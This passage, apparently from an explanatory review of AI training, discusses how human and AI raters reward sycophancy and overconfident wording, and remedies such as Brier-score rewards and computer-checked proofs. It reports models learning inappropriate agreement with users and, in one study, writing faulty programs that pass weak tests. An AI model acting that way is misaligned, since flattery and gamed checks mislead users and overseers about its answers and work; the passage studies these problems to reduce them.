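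AI raters can cause the same problem as human ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score a small model's answers on values they had chosen as likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. Rewarding these values instead of discouraging them increased the model's inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

Developers can also reward a model for stating the right level of confidence. Suppose that it gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and that its reward is 1 minus its squared error, calculated as in the Brier score. If it says 70%, its average reward is

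0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79.

If the model's stated confidence is 100%, its average score is only 0.70. Scoring answers this way removes the advantage of sounding sure, but the developer has to know which answers are right.

Reliable wording would be very useful to readers. In another part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants played 50 rounds of a game in which they decided whether to rely on an AI's answers. When confident wording always went with right answers and doubtful wording with wrong ones, they made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confidently wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the remaining rounds, when the wording was reliable. Early overconfidence may therefore make people worse at using a model's wording even after developers fix it, although each group had only 25 people.

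Other remedies change how developers use the ratings they already have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking for which kinds of claims the ratings reward agreement, then giving more weight to examples where the user needs correcting. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. But a penalty on all agreement would also discourage a model from confirming true beliefs, and to penalize only agreement with false beliefs, developers would need to know which beliefs are false.

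### Answers that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer, so nobody has to judge how convincing it sounds. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

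The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had confirmed that every step was valid. The style of the proof made no difference. Human judgment still mattered only in checking that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had to do. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

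A computer check helps only if it covers what people care about. In the programming task by Wen and colleagues, a computer ran only two simple tests on each program during training, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. Many important questions, such as whether a particular patient should have an operation, have no complete check.

### Answers that raters cannot check

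Raters who can see that an answer is wrong can reject it, however confident or friendly it sounds. So the prediction that training will make cues less valid mainly applies to answers that raters can't check, or won't because checking takes too long. Raters of these answers are like the participants in the study by Sah and colleagues who never learned whether their adviser was right, and who relied heavily on confidence. Similarly, the readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

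The closest direct evidence about such raters comes from Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions. Its crowdworkers could not look anything up, and they chose the truth less reliably on harder questions. But the experiment did not train a model on their choices. When the researchers adjusted answers to suit a scoring model based partly on other human ratings, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Wen and colleagues measured how training a model affected people's mistakes, but their readers had the passage in front of them and lacked only time.

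Researchers can count raters' mistakes only if they know the right answers themselves. They therefore study hard questions by withholding information from the raters or by using raters who know less than the researchers. Such studies can show how well non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, but they cannot directly show what happens when experts can't judge the model's answer either.
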